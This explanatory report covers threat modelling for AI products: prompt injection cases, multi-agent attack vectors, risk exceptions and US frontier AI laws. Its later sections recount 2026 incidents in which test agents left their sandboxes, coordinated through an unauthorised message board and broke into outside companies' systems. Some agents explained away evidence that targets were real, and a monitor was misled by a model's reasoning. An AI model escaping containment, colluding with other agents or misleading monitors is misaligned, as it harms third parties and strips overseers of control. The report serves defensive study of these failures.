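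Older research on AI fairness supports this. In 2020 Madaio, Stark and colleagues designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners. They found that checklists could formalise improvised processes and give more power to people already arguing for fairness. They also warned that people might misuse a checklist that didn't suit their work. They studied what practitioners needed from a checklist but did not measure whether products improved, and fairness reviewers don't face an attacker who adapts to the test. The study is therefore decent evidence that checklists can help people object, but weak evidence that they make AI systems more secure.

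Microsoft's experience with ordinary software also supports written requirements, provided someone maintains them. In an earlier post marking 20 years of the lifecycle, Microsoft described a compliance engine that stores the data behind each decision that a product has met a requirement. When Microsoft piloted a tool that scans code for flaws, teams resolved 92% of the resulting tasks in what Microsoft called a timely fashion. That figure doesn't measure whether attackers found fewer flaws.

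According to the same post, Microsoft added six requirements to the lifecycle in 2023, retired six and made major updates to 19. Unless an organisation retires old requirements, its list will eventually contain so many obsolete checks that people tick them without thinking, which is the behaviour Zunger criticises.

The unpredictability of AI also seriously complicates measuring how often injection succeeds, but it barely affects a test of whether the mail server rejects a message without an approval. A company can keep a short list of fixed checks like the mail-server test and leave teams more freedom in how they test the model. Open-ended analysis belongs in the threat model, and the checklist should contain the few requirements that every launch must meet.

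### What should trigger a revision

The table shows one way a company could decide who updates the threat model and release checklist for an email or recruiting assistant, and when. "Never" actions are those the threat model always forbids.

| Trigger | Who acts | What the team reruns | What blocks release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new attack on this product or a similar one | Head of security | The attack, variants of it, and a fresh adaptive attack on the affected feature | Any version of the attack that causes a "never" action |
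| A new tool or data source | The engineer adding it | The data-flow diagram, the Rule of Two, and all tests that involve the new permission | An unsupervised agent with all three of the rule's properties |
| A replaced model | The product's lead engineer | All stored attacks, a fresh adaptive attack, and tests of ordinary work | An attack success rate above the limit set beforehand |
| A supplier's change | The person who manages that supplier | A small set of stored attacks every day, and the full set if the results shift | A failed test, which stops the next release or turns off the affected feature |
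| A date, such as every six months | The owner of the threat model | The assumptions, open exceptions and new catalogue editions | An overdue review |

When a new attack hits another company, the difficult step is deciding whether it is relevant to your own. The head of security should have a deadline for that decision, perhaps two working days, and should record the reason if the answer is no, because the reason may stop being true. For example, a company whose product didn't load images could reasonably have decided that EchoLeak wasn't relevant, but only until a designer added images. Incidents inside a company's own test environment should count too, as they did for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 after their agents attacked outside systems.

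Before each release, the build system can automatically compare the agent's tools, permissions and model version with those in the approved threat model, and stop the release if they differ. This is more reliable than asking engineers to remember to report changes, particularly when a change looks too small to mention, such as giving an assistant read access to one more folder, which may take a single line of code.

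Testing everything before every release would be impractical for many products. Microsoft, for example, says it ships some services several times a day. A team working at that pace can replay a small set of attacks before each release and run the large test, with thousands of trials, only when a trigger in the table occurs.

A supplier's change is the hardest trigger to notice. The company with the recruiting assistant may rent its model from a developer who adjusts it without announcing every detail. A supplier could introduce a weakness as quietly as Microsoft repaired EchoLeak. A customer can ask for notice in the contract, or pay for a version of the model that stays the same if the supplier offers one. It can also watch for changes in the system's behaviour. Microsoft recommends recording normal patterns, such as how often an agent calls each tool and how much it retrieves, and raising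 an alert when they change.

A review on a fixed date covers what the other triggers miss. Ten minor changes can add up to a different product even if none was large enough to require a review. A team may also have relied on a false assumption from the start, and no event will prompt anyone to correct it. An overdue review should block the next release, as a failed test would, because the date only works if missing it has a consequence.

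The law can also trigger an update. Microsoft began requiring teams to list each product's software components in response to US Executive Order 14028.

### When the system gains another agent

Adding an agent can require a larger revision than adding a tool. If the recruiting company gives its assistant a helper agent that reads candidates' personal websites, the assistant will receive messages from an agent exposed to whatever strangers have published. A reviewer could still treat the update as minor, because the assistant's own list of tools might barely change.

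Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, listed 14 attack vectors in a six-agent system for analysing financial documents. Seven could also exist with a single agent, because they start with the user's input or with material from documents and tools. The other seven need several agents. In four of these, one agent misleads another through a message. In the other three, the attacker manipulates the orchestrator, which assigns tasks to the other agents. For example, the attacker might make it send compliance work to an agent with no compliance rules.

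The attacks through messages succeeded 31% of the time, and those on the orchestrator 28%. The rates would probably be lower for a 2026 product, because the models dated from 2024 and Paul and Nandy reported the highest rate among three models for each vector. The list of vectors should stay valid longer than the rates, because it depends mainly on how the agents connect.

Paul and Nandy report that signing every message between agents reduced the success rate of message attacks from 31% to 2.8%. A signature proves which agent sent a message, so it should stop an outsider from forging one. But if a website has already misled the helper agent, that agent will sign the harmful message itself. Limiting each agent's tools is more reliable, because even a misled agent can't use a tool that the surrounding software blocks. With all four defences in place, Paul and Nandy report an overall attack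 success rate of 4.2%, although their results for the separate categories average about 3.2%.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of security in multi-agent systems, recommends that threat models track changes in which agents belong to the system, who communicates with whom, where stored information came from, and what each agent is authorised to access. A company could add all four to its build system's comparison. If agents can create more agents, the comparison would also have to run while the product is in use, because the set of agents may change between releases.

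### Who accepts the remaining risk

Sometimes a company will want to launch even though a check has failed. Microsoft regards some residual risk as normal in AI systems, because nobody can make a model's behaviour fully predictable. But it says that if a team can't defend a feature without unacceptable harm to people, the team should rethink the feature rather than accept the risk by default.

The person who accepts a risk should have the power to delay the launch and should answer for any damage that results. This could be the head of security in a small company, but in a larger one it should usually be the head of the business unit, with written advice from the head of security. Otherwise the unit gets the revenue from an early launch while the security team takes the blame for a leak. The engineers who built the feature should not approve their own exception.

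These people may not be the ones at risk. If hidden text in a CV raises one candidate's score, the other candidates lose a fair chance at the job, and they will probably never find out. An exception should therefore state who could be harmed and the cost to the company.

The invented record below continues the example of an email assistant that testers could mislead in 3 of 60 scenarios.

| Field | Entry |
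|---|---|
| Failed check | Testers succeeded in 3 of 60 scenarios; the limit was 1 |
| What an attacker could do | Insert a false statement in a summary, but not send email or open other files |
| Who could be harmed | Employees who act on the summary, and anyone it describes |
| Temporary control | Each summary of an outside email links to the original |
| Accepted by | Head of the business unit, after written advice from the head of security |
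| Ends | After 60 days, or on any change of tool, data source or model, if that comes first |
| Evidence | Test logs, product version and the names of the testers |

The person who signed the exception accepted only the risk of a false summary, so the exception ends early if the product changes. If the assistant gains permission to pay invoices, for example, the same weakness might cost the company money. When an exception ends, the team has to pass the check, turn off the feature or request another exception. A second request should go to someone more senior, because an exception that a manager renews every two months is really a permanent change to the checklist.

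Someone also has to read the open exceptions together, because minor gaps can combine. In Copilot, a gap in the link filter combined with one in the list of approved sites. Two managers could each have accepted one of those gaps for a good reason without knowing about the other gap.

Microsoft advises against the traditional method of estimating risk by multiplying impact by likelihood, because a failure that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a global product. It recommends using impact to decide which risks to address first, and likelihood to decide how to respond. For example, a rare but severe failure might go to a human reviewer, while a frequent one needs an automatic control.

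The warning is sound, but multiplication can still work here if the team includes the number of interactions. With a billion interactions a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens about 1,000 times, which at $100 each is $100,000 in daily damage. The method is less reliable when there is an attacker, because a weakness that ordinary users would trigger once in a million interactions may work every time for someone who knows the right words. For prompt injection, the team should use the success rate from adaptive tests and ask how many people would have a reason to try.

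### What California and New York require

Until recently, companies could decide for themselves whether to review their threat models and release checklists. Two US states have now passed laws that require the largest AI developers to do so for catastrophic risks. California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The governor had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which aimed to prevent catastrophic harm from the most powerful models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes the working group on frontier models that he convened after the veto.

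New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a notice from the law firm Wiley. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of California's wording.

Both laws apply to frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Each large developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which explains how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk.

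| Duty | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Review the framework | At least once a year, § 22757.12(b)(1) | At least once a year, § 1421(2)(a) |
| Publish a material change and the reasons for it | Within 30 days, § 22757.12(b)(2) | Within 30 days, § 1421(2)(b) |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovering it, § 22757.13(c)(1) | Within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so, § 1422(3)(a) |
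| Report an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Within 24 hours, to a suitable authority, § 22757.13(c)(2) | Within 24 hours, to a suitable authority, § 1422(3)(b) |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation, § 22757.15 | $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one, § 1427(1) |

The New York deadline, which also appears in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), is stricter because it is much shorter and a developer can't postpone it by leaving an investigation unfinished once the facts support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. All frontier developers have to report incidents, but New York's penalties apply only to large ones. The law firm O'Melveny likewise describes California's penalty as applying to large developers.

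The laws come close to requiring a release gate. A framework must explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also state any criteria that trigger an update, and how the developer decides whether a modified model needs a new public report. When a large developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

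Under both laws, developers write their own thresholds and triggers, and New York can fine those that break them. This encourages companies to keep their promises, but also to promise little. A promise to update assessments after significant developments is easier to keep than a promise to repeat all tests within ten days of a successful attack. New York requires developers to describe their methods "in detail", a phrase missing from California's law, so New York's regulators may have a better argument against vague frameworks.

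California also requires its Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and developers (§ 22757.14). A fixed threshold such as 10^26 operations can go out of date, like any other checklist entry.

### Which duties reach ordinary prompt injection

Most prompt injections would fall far below these thresholds. Both states define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

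A critical safety incident has to involve one of the following:

- **Access to model weights.** Someone gains access to the numbers that make up a trained model, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- **Catastrophe.** A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- **Loss of control.** Developers lose control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- **Deception.** Outside a test meant to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

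Both laws define incidents by their effects, not by the attacker's method. Even if criminals had used EchoLeak to steal the contents of thousands of mailboxes, it would not have qualified unless the losses passed $1 billion or the theft led to one of the other outcomes. A prompt injection that spread from one company's assistant to the next and stole valuable trade secrets could in principle count, since both laws treat intangible property as property. New York excludes a fall in the value of a company's shares from the total losses.

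The company with the recruiting assistant has no duties under either law, because it rents a model and has never trained one of this size. It won't learn much from other companies' reports either. In California, developers and members of the public can report incidents confidentially through a portal on the state emergency services office's page, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act Reporting*. Both states exempt the reports from public records laws and will publish only anonymised, combined information, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York. Confidentiality may encourage fuller reports, but a security team that wants to reproduce an attack in its own tests will still depend on researchers and public catalogues.

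European rules on the most powerful models have a similar focus. Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must carry out adversarial testing and report serious incidents without undue delay. The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how they can meet such duties. A company that only builds an email assistant on somebody else's model would not normally count as such a provider.

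Britain's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, covers a much wider range of AI systems. Under the code, developers and operators should review their threat models regularly. Developers should also treat a major update as a new version and test its security again, which matches the model trigger in the table above. The code is voluntary, but the European standards body ETSI has since based a technical standard on it, which a customer could make binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract.

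Data protection law may set the strictest rules for the recruiting assistant, since CVs are personal data. Under Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, organisations should regularly test their security measures where appropriate. Under Article 33, an organisation that controls personal data must normally notify the regulator of a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If a hidden instruction made the assistant send a few hundred European candidates' CVs to a stranger, a small employer could have three days to report it. California, by comparison, gives frontier model developers 15 days to report a catastrophe, unless more people are in imminent danger.

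## Since July 2026: Checks added after AI agents attacked outside systems

Threat models for AI products have mostly described human attackers, such as a candidate who doctors a CV or a stranger who sends an email. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests, without being told to attack those organisations.

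The harm also happened before any launch, so a release checklist would have come too late to prevent it. OpenAI never intended to release the model that caused most of its incident, so that model might never have faced a launch review.

Developers switch off some safeguards in these tests to find out what the model itself can do. They also run the tests before release, when they know least about the model, so testing can be riskier than the launch. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company now considers a capable agent a substantial threat even where there is no sensitive information to steal, though it concedes that a test with only fictional targets may look low-risk. A threat model for a test therefore has to include other people's computers as assets and the model as a possible attacker. NCC Group advised designers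 in 2024 to treat the model as a potential attacker, but it was concerned with the product's own assets.

### Two sets of intrusions

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Some got stuck, bypassed the controls on internet access, and looked elsewhere for help with the test. They reached the public internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July and made this public the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

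That disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. It began on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, and by 24 July had found three intrusions by Claude models. It disclosed them on 30 July. In each case the model was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment the model was using.

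- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, one of which belonged to a security company. It then used that company's credentials to go further into its systems.
- An internal research model broke into a third company's application, but stopped once its written reasoning had identified the target as real.

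The earliest of the three intrusions happened in April. By 30 July Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

For two months before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had been using a shared internal service as a message board. Agents in separate tests and training runs left each other requests and information there, although OpenAI had meant them to work alone. OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble three times before the attack.

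| Date | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage were still unaware of the message board |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to a test whose agents were using the message board and probing the internal network | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
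| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the shared service | They closed the known flaw and rebuilt the service, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual use of internal accounts | Staff began stopping the tests, and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI's monitoring had therefore worked, at least in part. The observe step failed because what one group of staff saw did not reach the people who could have acted on it. The July repair was also narrow. The rebuild happened to erase the message board, but nobody had tried to stop agents from making another. The agents were back on the internet on 8 July and had a new message board the same day.

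OpenAI published two accounts of the incident on 26 August, and they differ on how bad this lapse was. In the technical report, OpenAI writes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) uses "should" instead. "Should" is easier to defend, because by 27 June the responders knew that agents in a test were probing the company's network, and pausing one test would probably have caused little disruption.

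### OpenAI's new rules for tests and training

In the chapter on security lessons, OpenAI advises organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction, or that human limits on attention and coordination will slow it down. OpenAI also stopped treating its own tests as contained when they had no direct internet access but could still reach shared services inside the company.

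High-risk model code now has to run in isolated virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, so that one failure should not let an agent out. OpenAI also concluded that checking these controls once is not enough, because small changes by different teams can open a gap over a few weeks. It is building tools that use its own models to attack the controls regularly.

OpenAI reviews its stopped tests and training runs one at a time. Each has to meet conditions on its environment, network access, prompts, monitoring and review before it can restart, and even lower-risk security tests get no automatic clearance. A company needs an inventory of its models before it can do this, because it can't apply these checks to a model it doesn't know is running. OpenAI staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work with the model family responsible, but six days later they found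 another version of the model still in use.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, in all training and tests that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. Under the most useful new rule, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default on 27 June, when the test continued because nobody had shown that it had to stop. The rule applies only to the most severe alerts, so its effect depends heavily on how OpenAI grades them.

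OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had used hindsight to improve its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour, so the result is more like passing a regression test than catching a new attack.

OpenAI is also changing how it trains its models. It now rewards them for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI is also teaching its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. In one exchange, an agent described running code on Hugging Face's systems as unauthorised in its reasoning and paused, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. This closely resembles indirect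 prompt injection, except that the text came from another of OpenAI's own agents.

### Anthropic's review and its rules for outside testers

Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that the review had missed. They showed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out a fourth intrusion, which had gone unnoticed since January.

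Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding all four again is a useful check on the method, but four known cases are too few to show how many incidents the scan would miss.

Anthropic had already begun a company-wide security drive in April and moved about 150 product engineers onto security, reliability and privacy. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admits that this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It paused outside security tests of unreleased models and resumed them under new rules, which it also follows itself. An organisation that tests a model with reduced cyber safeguards should now:

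- run the test in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation
- have the model try to break out of the sandbox beforehand, under close human supervision
- confirm that the task has a solution in principle
- state in every prompt which targets, actions and networks are in and out of scope
- monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity during the test, and end the exercise if it goes out of scope

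Anthropic also wants testers to write the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if someone has configured the sandbox wrongly. The statement "You do not have internet access" was false in all four incidents, so a model that reached a real website had some reason to treat the site as part of the exercise.

Confirming that a task has a solution can be hard, because developers want security tests that are too difficult for existing models, and a task that no model has solved may look the same as an impossible one. Whoever writes a task can prove that it is possible by supplying a working answer, but not when the task is to find flaws that nobody has found yet. For those tasks, OpenAI's approach of training the model to stop is a necessary second defence.

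Anthropic added internal software that looks for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for a manual review at the end of August. Reviewers may need rules too, because before the incidents they had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives. OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar mistake in June.

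### The test with no permitted solution

On 30 July, Anthropic described the intrusions as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. Sealing the sandbox would have been enough if that had been the whole explanation. Anthropic later revised this view and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

Anthropic had tested the first explanation by rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and editing the evidence. When the edits made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked anyway. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model had seemed reassuring because it stopped by itself, but in most reruns it continued. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which the model explains away evidence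 that would require it to stop, and partly to recklessness in pursuing the task.

Anthropic audits its models for such behaviour before release, but it admits that nothing in the audits pointed to a problem this severe. The audits had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope. Anthropic has now added three kinds of test to its standard pre-release checks.

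The first is a misconfigured capture-the-flag exercise on a simulated internet. The model can get the flag only by going outside the permitted scope, so it should stop. The second consists of ordinary software tasks that the model can't complete without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. The table shows the share of runs in which a model failed.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
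|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic's figures show that Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often than Mythos 5, although Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 did worse than all its other production models in every scenario. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave, but it took a severely harmful action in a third of the security exercises. A release decision therefore needs to consider both how often a model tries to leave the sandbox and how often it takes severely harmful actions.

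The third test is a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. None of Anthropic's production models carried out the attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat carried it out in 38% of runs, which at least shows that a model can fail the test.

Anthropic warns that the rates in the security exercise are probably too high, because the software running it is designed to provoke bad behaviour. The models also took severely harmful actions only after stating that some part of the situation was fake, which was true in the simulation. The test can't easily distinguish a model that has recognised the simulation from one that would also call the real internet fake, and better software may not solve this problem.

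The results will affect releases only if Anthropic also decides what rate is too high. Its account of choosing the final version of Mythos 5 shows why. Anthropic had trained two versions, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. The version without them did slightly worse on tests of its behaviour, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now calls removing the exercises a mistake. A limit set in advance might not have changed the decision, since tests at the time showed so little difference, but someone would have had to record why usability outweighed even a small decline.

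### The last incident or the whole class?

The table below lists the main new checks and the assumptions they replace. The wording of the assumptions is reconstructed from the companies' accounts.

| Assumption before | Event | New check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: a test without direct internet access is contained | Agents got online in May and again in July | Two independent layers of network controls, which OpenAI's own models attack regularly |
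| OpenAI: agents in separate runs work separately | Agents shared information and took instructions through a message board | Monitoring for unauthorised communication, and training to distrust such instructions |
| OpenAI: a test can continue while staff investigate an alert | Staff let a test continue after the alert of 27 June | A pause, for the most severe alerts, unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false |
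| Anthropic: an outside tester's sandbox is closed | Four exercises had internet access | Verification before every evaluation, and monitoring that can end a run |
| Anthropic: audits before release will reveal severe misbehaviour | The audits gave no warning | Three new tests, including an exercise with no permitted solution |

Isolation covers the broadest class of cases because it doesn't depend on why an agent tries to leave its environment, but it can still fail. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch, describes an OpenAI agent that reached a public chatbot during a training task. Press Trust of India dated the incident to 20 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI had described its new controls. Either the controls had a gap or they did not yet cover that training run. OpenAI paused training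 and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security.

Isolation also can't help when a test needs the internet. The UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test that required the institute to give it internet access. Clear limits in the prompt and a monitor that can end the run might have helped, and Anthropic's new rules require both.

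Monitoring could in principle catch behaviour that nobody predicted, but Anthropic found a weakness that also matters to OpenAI. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. For the internal research model, however, the monitor issued an alert only because the model's reasoning mentioned the harm. Developers should therefore run one monitor that reads the reasoning and another that sees only the actions.

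The simulation of the attack on Hugging Face is the narrowest of the new checks and is worth keeping only as a regression test. The exercise with no permitted solution covers much more, since impossible tasks contributed to the incidents at both companies. It would cover even more if Anthropic kept changing the setting, because a model could otherwise learn to recognise one kind of exercise and stop only in that kind.

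OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble this one, and Anthropic thinks its tests probably have other gaps. Anthropic also did not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, so it can't be sure that its new training removes the cause.

### Moving the gate from launch to training

OpenAI's main rules for dangerous capabilities are in its Preparedness Framework, which sets thresholds and the safeguards a model needs once it crosses one. In August, OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Constantin also reported that the new monitoring uses about 20% of computing power, so managers will be under pressure to narrow it. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model at the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity for the first time.

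It is unclear who will maintain the framework. According to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this. By early December, OpenAI did not appear to have published the rewritten framework.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes new checks. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before outside customers can use it. The company trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models continuously try to break out. It cites its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of its new caution.

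These gates are an improvement because two of the three stages they cover come before launch. OpenAI writes that its internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, but the gates would be stronger if the group had to approve each step for the most capable models.

OpenAI also revised its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, on 29 October. Under the new version, models should follow what people intend, not just their literal instructions. An agent that met this standard would not steal the answers to a test it was given. But CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that, according to OpenAI, its current models do not yet fully reflect the document. Organisations therefore can't count it as a defence in their threat models.

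OpenAI's leaders have since proposed requiring every developer to show adequate safeguards before a model crosses a set capability threshold. InfoCom notes that the proposal doesn't specify who would enforce this. It would measure capability mainly by how well a model predicts text, and outsiders can't verify the scores that OpenAI has published. If only the developer can check a score, any decision based on it would be easy to dispute.

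Companies that only rent a model also need a check before testing begins, though a much simpler one. Suppose testers ask the recruiting assistant to get a reference from someone whose email address no longer works. If the test copy can send real email, it might write to the candidate's current employer instead. The company should first confirm that the test copy's mail server delivers nothing outside the company. The tests should then include a few impossible requests to see whether the assistant stops.

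### What outsiders have checked

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's agents and published their findings on 26 August. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the test was scored, whereas OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. But OpenAI also reports that many agents already had the right answer and continued because they wrongly assumed that the scoring also checked their method. Keeping the answers out of reach would therefore have removed only part of the motive.

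Less independent evidence is available about Anthropic. Its agreement with METR covers all four intrusions, runs for an initial eight weeks, and lets employees share confidential information. METR did not appear to have published the results by early December, though it had published two separate reviews of the company. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. The other review, from 5 November, examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research and is separate from the investigation of the intrusions (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Until METR reports on the intrusions, the claim that there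 were only four serious cases depends on Anthropic's own search.
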